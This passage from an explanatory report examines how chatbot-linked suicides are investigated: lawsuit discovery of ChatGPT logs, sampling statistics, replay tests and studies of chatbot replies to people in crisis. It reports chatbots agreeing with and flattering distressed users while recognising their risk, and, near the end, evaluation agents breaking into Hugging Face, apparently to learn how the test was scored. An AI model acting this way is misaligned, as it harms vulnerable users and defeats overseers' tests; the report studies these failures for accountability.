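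A judge in a suicide case could still prefer a narrower search. OpenAI cited a 2021 dispute over the weight-loss app Noom, in which another New York federal judge allowed the plaintiffs to see only chats that matched search terms. The other chats contained users' personal troubles and anxieties about food. Wang considered the Noom case different because OpenAI's defence made its whole sample relevant. If a company tells a jury that its chatbot usually responds well to distressed users, it might expose those users' chats to discovery for the same reason.

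On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more anonymous conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. OpenAI had not fully complied by 18 March. Logs from before and after a safeguard is introduced allow a direct comparison, so the Raines' lawyers could ask for a similar set covering the weeks on either side of 12 February 2025.

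### What 20 million conversations can show

The original sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those on ChatGPT's enterprise plan, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). It covers the weeks around May 2024, when OpenAI published its first Model Spec and released GPT-4o, but ends before the Model Spec's February 2025 revision and the months in which the Raines say their son's crisis worsened.

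Such a large sample is useful because serious failures may be very rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about suicide and that one in 100 of those contains a dangerous reply. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 20,000 conversations about suicide, 200 of them with a dangerous reply. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain no dangerous replies.

Wang noted that OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

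n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of conversations needed, p is the expected failure rate and e is the acceptable margin of error. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. To measure a rate of one in 100,000 to within a fifth of its value, p is 0.00001 and e is 0.000002, so n is about 9.6 million. With 200 dangerous replies, researchers could begin to see whether failures were more common in some model versions or in longer conversations. Each log in the New York sample is a whole conversation, so they could also read the messages that came before each dangerous reply.

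The October 2026 court papers include a real count of this kind. OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the chats were a random sample, that count would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 per million. That is rare, but if OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, they would contain about 24,000 verbatim outputs at the observed rate. The count is one party's claim, and it depends on how much matching text the expert required. In a suicide case, the experts would have to argue about what makes a reply dangerous, which is harder to define than copying.

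The missing chats could distort the measured rate of dangerous replies, because people may be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide, or to use a temporary chat for it, than one about a recipe. If the sample omitted 5% of ordinary conversations but 40% of those with a dangerous reply, the measured rate would be about 63% of the true one (0.60 / 0.95). Collecting more chats in the same way would not correct the error.

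### Why the sample may not show one person's decline

A random sample of conversations is poorly suited to following one user. Lee puts the New York sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs and Anderson Kill at 1%, but both figures are too high. The sample contained 20 million logs and OpenAI held tens of billions. Even if the total were only 20 billion, the sample would be 0.1% of it. If the man in the composite case had opened a new chat on each of 60 nights, a 0.1% sample would have a 5.8% chance of including any of his chats and about a 1 in 600 chance of including two or more.

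Even with two chats, a researcher might not be able to tell that both came from the same man, because OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. The researcher would then see a good reply to one sad person and a bad reply to another, and would miss that the man had become more desperate and that the chatbot's replies had changed.

A family can ask for every conversation in its relative's account and see how that person's chats changed over time. To learn whether other users followed the same course, experts would need a sample of accounts rather than conversations, with a code linking each user's chats. That would intrude much more on users' privacy than a sample of separate conversations. OpenAI reminded the court that after AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed users in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of them. Months of linked conversations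 could be at least as revealing as a search history.

### What came out besides the logs

By March 2026 the parties in New York had produced more than a million documents, along with source code and large data sets, and had taken more than 180 depositions. Some of this material showed what executives had said in private. In filings unsealed on 17 September, the news organisations quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*. That could damage OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT does not compete with news sites. An equally frank message about suicidal users would be strong evidence of what the company knew.

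Evidence from one lawsuit doesn't automatically become available in another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept a notebook about his work, which the company produced in its litigation with Elon Musk but refused to produce in the New York copyright suits. On 30 January, Susman Godfrey (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs, asked Judge Wang to order OpenAI to produce the notebook and testimony from the Musk case. In March she ordered the company to hand over parts of the notebook. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that in May she ordered it to produce depositions of Brockman, Sam Altman and others. Families who wanted the same testimony would have to make their own request and explain how it is relevant to a suicide.

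How much testimony reveals also depends on the witness and the lawyers. In April 2026 a judge gave the plaintiffs more time to question an OpenAI employee because he had been unprepared and the company's lawyers had objected repeatedly, according to Law360's running docket page, *In Re* (2025).

Defendants can use discovery too. OpenAI sought the prompts that produced the copied articles quoted in The New York Times's complaint, and asked to question the consultant who worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). In a case about a death, a company could ask for the person's phone, medical records and chats with other chatbots. Families may find that painful, but those records could help establish what caused the death.

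### Where the California cases stand

Discovery in the coordinated California lawsuits against OpenAI, JCCP 5431, is much less visible. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California order that coordinated them barred discovery motions until a new judge took over. Parties who had already exchanged requests still had to try to resolve disputes over incomplete answers. In an earlier memorandum, the plaintiffs' lawyers had predicted "terabytes" of data and depositions of many company witnesses.

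Judge Ethan Schulman now manages the cases. In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to avoid disagreement and duplicated work, and said he would change the team if they failed to cooperate.

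The arrangement could make discovery cheaper. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the lawsuits as arising from GPT-4o, so one set of launch reviews and training records could serve all the families, though each family would still need their relative's transcript and deployment record. But if the lead lawyers don't request an important record, every family could go without it.

As of December 2026, the leadership order is the latest step to have received much attention. It is unclear from public reports whether Schulman has since ruled on chat logs, employee testimony or access to the models, or set a trial date. A case with this many parties can continue for months through private negotiation and routine orders that newspapers don't cover.

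### Gaps that a court order can't fill

A judge can't order a company to produce a record that no longer exists or that nobody made. A missing record is stronger evidence that something didn't happen if the company reliably kept such records. Suppose that if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the February 2025 rules, there would be a 90% chance of a trace in its training files, and a thorough search finds none. That result would be ten times as likely if OpenAI had not used the rules as if it had (1 / 0.1). If the company recorded or kept only half of such changes, the result would be only twice as likely.

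Plaintiffs must also rely on the company's description of its own systems. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations asked for sanctions in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs. OpenAI had earlier accused the plaintiffs of telling a false story to widen discovery, as Whitford (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes 'false narrative' aimed at expanded ChatGPT discovery in US*. If the allegation about the search tools is true, the plaintiffs spent two years negotiating over a technical obstacle that was smaller than they thought. Families suing over a death would likewise depend on the company to tell them which safety logs it keeps.

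Lawyers look for evidence that helps them win, which may not include a full explanation of the failure. The Raines could win their product liability claim without proving which reward signal made GPT-4o so agreeable. Once their lawyers had enough to persuade a jury, they would have little reason to pay engineers to keep looking for the cause, and OpenAI would have little reason to find it for them. The company may have already investigated a death, but if its lawyers directed that investigation, legal privilege could keep the findings out of discovery.

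Much of what the lawyers find stays private. Courts usually issue a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. This makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive records and protects people whose chats are included. It also means a family's expert could learn why a model failed but be unable to tell other families or researchers. OpenAI filed its October 2026 brief in New York under seal, with a redacted version for the public. The Raine transcripts are also under seal, at least in part, and a settlement can keep such material private permanently.

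### Experts and the judges who screen them

Training data and system logs mean little to most jurors, so each side pays experts to interpret them. The parties in New York expected to serve 35 to 40 expert reports. Two competent experts can reach different answers from the same logs if they choose different definitions, as the count of verbatim outputs suggests. Lawyers tend to hire experts whose approach helps their client.

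Judges can exclude an expert whose method is too weak. In federal court, where Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is suing, they follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and ask whether others can test the method, whether specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. In California's state courts, the leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant company claimed hundreds of millions of dollars in lost profits, relying on an expert who compared it with the industry's largest firms. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's opinion as speculation.

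A similar objection would apply to an expert who read only the excerpts in the Raine complaint and concluded that training for engagement had caused the replies. The conclusion might be right, but the excerpts fit several causes equally well. An expert who had compared model versions and could state an error rate would be harder to exclude. Experts on what caused the injury may have more trouble, because nobody has measured how much a bad reply raises the risk of suicide. Judges admit evidence that is good enough for a jury to weigh, so an expert's conclusion can be admitted and still be wrong.

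This process is slow. The news organisations asked for ChatGPT logs in May 2024 and waited 20 months for Stein's ruling. In November 2026 they were still waiting for him to decide whether they could win without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). They could also afford litigation that would exhaust most families, which is one reason for grieving relatives to join a coordinated case.

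Discovery is so far the only process that lets a private claimant compel a developer to produce its internal records. OpenAI wanted to use its own searches to pick the relevant chats from a sample, but the judges refused. The plaintiffs' experts could therefore examine the whole sample and check what those searches would have missed.

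## Reconstructing a failure from logs and repeated tests

Suppose the vendor in the composite case has handed over every message in discovery. An investigator can read the whole conversation but can't tell from it which part of the system produced the last reply. To find out, engineers have to rebuild the system as it was that night, run it again and see what changes the reply, but they can rebuild only the parts that somebody recorded.

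### What to record for each reply

Ezell and colleagues' list of useful evidence includes system prompts, change logs, and settings such as the version and temperature. The report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* has fields for the model's name and version and a description of how people were using it. Someone investigating a death linked to a chatbot needs more than a name and version, because each missing item leaves a possible explanation that nobody can test.

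| Item | What the record should hold | Explanation that nobody can test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot identifier | A code for the exact weights behind the reply | One update introduced the fault |
| System prompt | The full text in force at that moment | An instruction was missing or harmful |
| Memory | The notes that the system inserted before this reply | A note about earlier warnings was wrong or absent |
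| Context | The text that the model read, after any cuts | Early warnings had dropped out of the text |
| Sampling settings | The temperature and other settings that control random choice | The settings made an unusual reply more likely |
| Classifier results | Each score, the threshold and the action that followed | The classifier missed the danger, or a high score triggered nothing |
| Experiment group | Any trial version running on the account | The fault was in a version that few users had |
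| Times | The time of each event, in a form that reveals later editing | A change took effect just before the reply |

A product name can't replace the snapshot identifier. Infobae's *Lo que hizo OpenAI cuando los usuarios de ChatGPT perdieron el contacto* (2025), a Spanish version of a New York Times investigation, reports that updates in early 2025 made ChatGPT act more like a friend and confidant. Two people could have used "GPT-4o" a month apart and received replies from models with different weights.

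The same article reports that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. This seems to conflict with the Raines' allegation that the company's systems scored their son's messages in real time, though both could be true if nobody used the scores.

The context needs its own entry because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the software has to drop or summarise some of it. Suppose the man in the composite case wrote plainly about suicide in the second week, and the software had dropped that message from the context by the eighth week. Anyone reading the full transcript would think the model had ignored a clear warning, when the text it received was much less alarming.

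Companies often try a change on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. Suppose the man was in a trial group whose version gave the dangerous reply once in 20 attempts, while the standard version gave it once in 2,000. If nobody recorded his group, engineers would probably test the standard version. They would have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous reply in 1,000 runs, and might conclude that the one he received was extremely unlikely.

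The times have to be trustworthy too, since the company that keeps the log may also be the defendant. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that exposes later editing. The software computes a hash, a short code that depends on every character of an entry, and stores it in the next entry. If someone later alters the entry for 10 March, its hash no longer matches the stored copy, and a checking program finds the mismatch. An insider who controlled the entire log could recompute all the later hashes, so somebody outside the company should hold a recent one. The method also can't detect an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false when written.

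Ojewale and colleagues' log also records human decisions, including who approved a release and on what conditions, a history that outsiders lack for Tessa. They wrote a small open-source program to show that developers could add such a log without much extra code, but they did not test it on a large chatbot's traffic.

To protect privacy, they suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping fuller records under stricter access controls. A replay test requires the full text to be stored somewhere. A hash can confirm that a recovered system prompt is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the prompt from it. Storing the prompts need not take much space. If a million users shared one prompt for a week, the company could store it once and put a short reference to it in each reply's record.

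Even a perfect log would show the order of events but not their causes, or in the paper's words, "traceability but not causal explanation". If the company changed its system prompt on Monday and the replies got worse on Tuesday, the new prompt may be the cause, but it would take an experiment to show that.

### Running the conversation again

A replay test is that experiment. In the composite case it would have five steps:

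1. Engineers restore the snapshot, system prompt, memory, settings and safeguards from the night of the reply.
2. They load the stored conversation up to the man's last message, including the chatbot's earlier replies. If the chatbot wrote new replies from the beginning, his stored messages would no longer fit them.
3. Before anyone sees a result, clinicians write down what counts as a failure, such as praising his remark without asking what he meant.
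4. The system writes the next reply many times, and clinicians grade each one without knowing which version wrote it.
5. Engineers change one part, repeat the runs, and restore that part before changing another.

The third step matters because researchers still have no standard approach to analysing such logs (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*). Two teams could choose different definitions after looking at the replies and report different failure rates from the same runs.

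These invented results show how the comparison might come out.

| Version of the system | Failures in 200 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| As it was that night | 60 | 30% |
| Memory removed | 56 | 28% |
| Context cut to the last 20 messages | 12 | 6% |
| System prompt from a month earlier | 54 | 27% |
| Previous snapshot | 58 | 29% |

Removing the memory made little or no difference. With 200 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of two. A fall from 30% to 6% is too large to plausibly be chance, so something about the long conversation was a large part of the cause.

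Either the length or the content of the earlier conversation could have caused the failure, because cutting the context removes both. To test which it was, engineers could replace the early weeks with an equally long conversation about gardening. If the failure rate stayed near 30%, length would be the better explanation. If it fell to 6%, the cause would more likely be what the man and the chatbot had written to each other.

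The rates also help estimate whether the long context caused the bad reply the man received. By the formula for the probability of causation, a failure rate five times as high gives (5 − 1) / 5, or an 80% chance that it did, and a 20% chance that the reply would have been bad anyway.

Changing one part at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose a model snapshot prone to flattery and a carelessly written system prompt would each be enough to produce the bad reply. Replacing only one would leave the failure rate unchanged, so engineers who tried each in turn would wrongly rule out both. To catch this, they would have to test combinations of parts. Four parts with two settings each make 16 versions, or 3,200 runs at 200 per version. The computing would be cheap for a vendor, but a clinician who spent two minutes on each reply would need more than 100 hours to review them all.

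### Why identical runs differ

A language model can give different answers to the same text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely words, and the seed is a number that starts the random sequence. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable word, so in principle every run should give the same answer.

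Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much four small open models varied in their responses to the same request. Each model received 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels on different runs. Even at temperature 0, this happened for 5% to 12% of the requests.

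Some of the variation at temperature 0 probably came from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, and some came from the judge, which labelled responses inconsistently. Switching judges also changed the share of requests to Llama 3.1 that had mixed labels, from 32% to 27%. A replay test therefore needs to check its graders as well as the chatbot.

Requests about self-harm were the most stable kind in the study, and on average 99% of their runs received the same label. But there were only 15 of them, and they came from collections of openly harmful requests, while the man in the composite case requested nothing. Larsen found less stability in prompts of several sentences and in prompts the models complied with more often, so a sad, ambiguous message after weeks of friendly talk may well produce more varied replies.

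A single replay is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is 30%, an engineer who runs the conversation once has a 70% chance of getting a good reply.

### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs on average once in 500 runs has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a single run and a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 500 runs. It takes about 1,500 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

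If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the same formula would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs. After 1,000 runs without a failure, statisticians therefore treat 0.3% as the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this limit.

A rate of 0.3% can still affect many people. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million users a week have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each sent one message with a 0.3% chance of a dangerous reply, about 3,600 people a week would receive such a reply.

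Failure to reproduce a harmful reply in repeated tests doesn't cast doubt on a genuine transcript. Families sue after a harmful reply, however rare, so an investigator may be looking for something that happens once in 100,000 runs.

Comparing two versions takes far more runs than finding one failure. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new system prompt halves a failure rate of one in 500. They would need about 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

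With the model's weights, investigators could calculate how probable the bad reply's exact words were under each version of the context, without waiting for the reply to appear in a test. If its opening sentence had a probability of 0.004 with the full context and 0.0002 with a short one, the full context made those words 20 times as likely. However, this method measures only one wording, and a model can express the same bad advice in thousands of ways.

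### Testing for an alignment gap

A replay test can identify which part contributed to the failure, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done better. To test that, engineers can show the same model snapshot the man's messages without the rest of the chat, presented as text from a stranger. They ask it to rate the risk of suicide from 0 to 10, wording the question in many different ways. They also include harmless messages that look similar, such as a man writing that his family will have an easier time once he has moved out.

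If the model rates the man's messages at 7 or higher under 92 of 100 wordings, but rates the harmless ones that high under only 10, it can tell them apart. If the harmless messages also scored 7 or higher under 92 wordings, the high ratings would show only that the model rates messages as dangerous whether or not they are.

Correct ratings alongside bad replies suggest an alignment gap, but confirming one also requires showing that the model could have responded well. Engineers can test this by asking the model to write the reply a crisis counsellor would send and having clinicians grade it.

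One objection is that the question tells the model what to look for, which nobody did in the chat. A model might find a warning when asked to search for one but miss it in a conversation about work and sleep. Under the Codex paper's definition, this would still be an alignment gap, because changing the prompt was enough to bring out the ability. But the test result would not show that the model had recognised the danger during the original chat.

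The Codex researchers' objection about strange input is more serious here, because a snapshot that rates short messages accurately might not do so after two months of text. Engineers can check this by asking the snapshot for the rating again at the end of the full conversation. If its ratings are still accurate there, an alignment gap is much more likely.

If a model rates messages wrongly under many wordings of the prompt, that suggests it lacks the ability to rate them correctly. But investigators can't try every wording, and a small amount of extra training might bring out an ability that no prompt did. Training can also teach a model to avoid diagnosing people, so it might give a cautious middle score to a message it could have recognised as dangerous. Asking the model which of two messages a counsellor should answer first might get around this. If investigators conclude that the model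 lacks the ability, their report should list the wordings and training that the engineers tried, so that others can try something else.

### What outsiders have tested

Researchers outside the companies rarely have old snapshots or deployment records, so they simulate users and test whatever is available. Liao, Lim and colleagues tested eight configurations of public chatbots in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026). They wrote profiles of six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. One model played the person for 20 turns, and another graded the conversation. They ran ten conversations for each combination of configuration, person and stage, or 960 in all.

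The researchers counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if the grader flagged at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that things were hopeless or taking the place of professional care. This happened in 10.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% with GPT-5.5, 35.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.5% with Grok 4.3 and 92.5% with a Character.AI character presented as a therapist.

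Grok's results look like an alignment gap. According to the grader, Grok recognised the risk in 85.0% of its conversations. It recognised the risk in 42 (70%) of the 60 conversations in which the person had an explicit plan. All 60 reached the threshold for high-intensity harm, so those 42 included both recognition of the risk and repeated harmful behaviour.

However, the grading model inferred recognition of the risk from the wording of Grok's replies, and nobody asked Grok to rate the risk in a neutral setting. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the failures came from system prompts, training, product design or something else. Six experts reviewed the grading model's definitions, but their agreement with the definitions doesn't show that the model applied them correctly. With ten conversations per combination, a product that never failed in those tests could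 still have a true failure rate of up to 26%.

For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (November 2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues collected 18 reported real-life cases of suicide, anorexia, psychosis and other harms. GPT-5 helped turn them into 2,160 invented scenarios, varying the person's age, sex and income, and wrote all the user's messages in advance. Four models then replied to these messages, in 8,640 conversations. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm less likely, made it more likely or had little effect.

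About 37% of the replies made harm more likely. In the suicide scenarios, 91.9% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, while 58.7% of replies from Sao10K Euryale, a model that people often use for role-play, made it worse. GPT-5 did worse when the signs were subtle. Across all the harms, 76.4% of its replies to early distress were helpful, compared with 93.0% at the fourth stage of a crisis.

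GPT-5 had written the simulated people's messages beforehand, so they got worse however well the chatbot replied, and the study can't show what the replies would do to a person. The judge saw a description of each scenario that included its bad ending, which invites hindsight bias, but it did not see the earlier messages, so it could easily miss a gradual decline. Some of the source cases also rest on allegations, including that of a 16-year-old American whose family says ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A simulation based on that claim can show how models respond in a similar situation, but not whether the claim is true.

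Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used no system prompts, so their results describe models apart from the products that use them. Liao and colleagues tested whole products and could not remove any part.

Neither study included GPT-4o, the model in most of the lawsuits. If a current chatbot failed in 10% of simulated crises, that would be almost no evidence about whether GPT-4o had a particular fault in March 2025, because the company has changed the weights, instructions and safeguards since then. Twenty turns with a simulated user also can't reproduce months of messages from a real one. An investigator could still use such studies to decide what to test first. For example, the figures for Grok are a good reason not to assume that a chatbot that mentions the risk will handle it safely.

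### GPT-4o after its withdrawal

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the day after Bowen Wan's death. IBTimes UK reports that nobody found her for two days, and by then ordinary users could no longer ask the same model the same questions in ChatGPT.

OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would stay available through its API, the service developers use to send text to a model from their own software, and some versions remained there. OpenAI shut down one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, on 17 February, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. VentureBeat describes that version as a chat-only model separate from the full GPT-4o. *Deprecations* also gives 23 October as the scheduled removal date for the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o.

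An outsider who ran the Raine conversations through the API would test a model without ChatGPT's memory, system prompt or safeguards. They might also test the wrong version of GPT-4o. OpenAI changed the model during the months when Adam Raine used it, so the May 2024 snapshot may not have produced any of the replies he received. Safeguards can also become unavailable, as when OpenAI removed its older text moderation models from the API in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued.

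OpenAI apparently keeps the weights of at least some retired models, because it tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown date. A judge could order a replay test on OpenAI's own computers if the company still had the right snapshot of the model and the rest of the system. Since February 2026, a faithful test of ChatGPT with GPT-4o has required OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

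Families therefore have a reason to ask the company early to preserve the model and its safeguards as well as the chats. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API, and at least three months' notice for chat versions. But the news organisations in New York waited 20 months for a final ruling on chat logs.

### Asking ChatGPT to explain itself

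A family without any of these records can still ask the chatbot what went wrong. Laura Reiley, a journalist, did so after her only daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died in February 2025. Reiley says in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that Sophie was sleeping badly and feeling anxious in the autumn of 2024. Months after Sophie died, her best friend found a long ChatGPT history on her laptop, according to IBTimes UK's *29-Year-Old Died by Suicide After Turning to ChatGPT*. Sophie had used a widely shared prompt to make the chatbot play a therapist called Harry, and had told it about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her family and her therapist.

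Reiley doesn't think ChatGPT alone caused Sophie's death. The magazine Complex reports that she gave ChatGPT the manuscript of her forthcoming book about Sophie and asked it to evaluate its own conduct. It answered that ChatGPT "did wrong" and that "an apology is warranted", but that these failures weren't proof it had caused the death.

ChatGPT wrote this apparent confession in response to a manuscript by Sophie's mother, more than a year after Sophie's last conversation. By then, OpenAI had replaced the models Sophie could have used. A chatbot that tends to agree with people would probably apologise to a grieving parent whether the fault lay in its training, the Harry prompt or a missing safeguard, so the apology doesn't favour any of these causes. Someone could test how much the framing mattered by posing as a company lawyer, uploading the same chats and asking whether ChatGPT had behaved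 reasonably.

The original snapshot could not have given a better explanation. A model has no record of the calculations behind its earlier replies when a new conversation starts. If a user pastes in an old reply and asks for the reason behind it, the model generates a plausible explanation from the text, as it would for text written by someone else. Reasoning text that a company saved at the time is better evidence, though it may be incomplete.

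ChatGPT may still be right that the replies were inadequate. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the chats, similarly said the chatbot seemed to respond to Sophie's immediate requests instead of recognising the wider risk. Other clinicians could read the same chats and agree or disagree, but they would be judging the quality of the replies, and a bad reply can have many causes. ChatGPT's explanation of those causes to Reiley was new text, not a record of what had happened inside the system. If OpenAI has kept the snapshot, engineers could learn more by running Sophie's conversations with and without the Harry prompt.

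## Who may see the records and which incidents must be disclosed

Sophie Rottenberg's family can read her conversations with ChatGPT because a friend found them on her laptop. If she had deleted them, her parents would have had to ask OpenAI, which might not have kept a copy. A company's obligation to show records to an outsider depends on who is asking, and hardly anyone has a right to everything an investigator would need.

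Living users have the best access to their own records. ChatGPT lets them export their conversations, and privacy laws in the EU and California give people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In Europe that right may cover a risk score attached to someone's account, because the EU's highest court has treated assessments of a person as personal data. The right wouldn't cover the model snapshot. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't protect the data of people who have died, but member states can make their own rules for it.

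Most U.S. states, including California and Connecticut, have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which covers an executor's access to a dead person's online accounts. People can use a will or a company's online setting to decide in advance who may read their accounts. If someone left no instructions, the executor can usually get a list of that person's electronic communications but needs a court order for the contents.

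Lawmakers wrote these rules with email in mind, and it is unsettled whether a message to a chatbot counts as a communication. If it does, the sister in the composite case would need a court order to read her brother's two months of chats. If the chats are more like stored files, the company would normally have to give them to her once she became his executor.

### The Soelberg chats

The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, are both suing over the deaths, but they have different claims to his ChatGPT conversations. Soelberg's estate acts on behalf of the user. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate can't request the chats as her data, even though they may help explain why she died.

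First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in December 2025. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported the bank's allegation that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. According to Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025), the bank also alleged that the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason. The strength of that reason depends on who signed the agreement and what it covers. OpenAI's public statement on the lawsuit addressed neither point.

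The bank's lawyers didn't have the full chat history, so they relied on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media, including several hours of YouTube videos of him scrolling through his chats. Collins and colleagues noted that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing himself or his mother. This tells us little about the chats he didn't post, because if he was planning violence, he had good reason to leave those conversations out. The lack of such discussion also doesn't help the bank, which has to connect the chatbot's replies to the killing.

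When the bank sued OpenAI, its lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", referring to cases in which AI had targeted family members and others (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). He was predicting what the logs would show, since his client said it still lacked the full history. Sources also disagree on the date of the deaths. Courthouse News gives 3 August, while Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, gives 5 August. An investigator would need the right date, and the time of each message, to know what ChatGPT wrote in the final hours.

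Both estates can ask a judge to order production of the records, as the news organisations did in New York. The federal case has since moved from Judge Seeborg to Judge William Orrick, according to Hagens Berman's case page.

### Regulators, investigators and researchers

A regulator can often demand records without first suing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom can collect online records for a coroner investigating a child's death, although some chatbots fall outside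 its powers.

These powers help families only indirectly. A state attorney general looks for breaches of the law and can settle without publishing the records. The British arrangement is closer to what a family needs because a coroner has to answer questions about one death, but an inquest isn't designed to find out which part of a model failed.

Independent investigators have no general right to see the records, so they depend on an invitation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders enough material to study the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' actions, reasoning and messages. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,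 and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Redwood Research, another outside group, published its own report on the same day.

A press statement would not have let METR count the agents or test ideas about their purpose. METR also published within about six weeks of the attack, much faster than discovery produced chat logs in New York. But OpenAI could choose whom to invite. The central records were also messages between software agents, whereas opening a dead person's chats requires answering the privacy question too.

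Researchers mostly get access to records through partnerships with companies. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Such partnerships can produce good research, but the company decides which questions it will supply data for. Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI labs develop their responses to suicide largely in isolation, partly because legal and competitive worries limit what they share. In March 2026, their organisation brought together more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices, under rules that let participants use what they heard but not attribute it without consent.

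Anyone can read the AI Incident Database's *Laura Reiley* page, which describes Sophie's death. The page draws on her mother's published essay, so it makes the case easier to find but adds no evidence from inside OpenAI.

### Altman, Reiley and the consent of the dead

Mark Guiducci, the editor of Vanity Fair, raised Sophie's death with Sam Altman in an interview published on 5 October 2026. An OpenAI publicist tried to move the conversation on, but Altman stayed to answer. Guiducci asked whether OpenAI would use the conversations of users in crisis to improve its mental health protocols, according to Infobae's *OpenAI interrumpe entrevista a Sam Altman* (2026).

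Altman said these were among the hardest questions the company faced, and that experts weren't sure what to do either. Infobae quoted him as saying "probably not" to giving researchers private data without people's consent, and took this to mean he hadn't entirely ruled it out. The longer quotation in TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026) shows that he immediately corrected himself to "not without their consent". He added that OpenAI wanted to work with the community on mental health.

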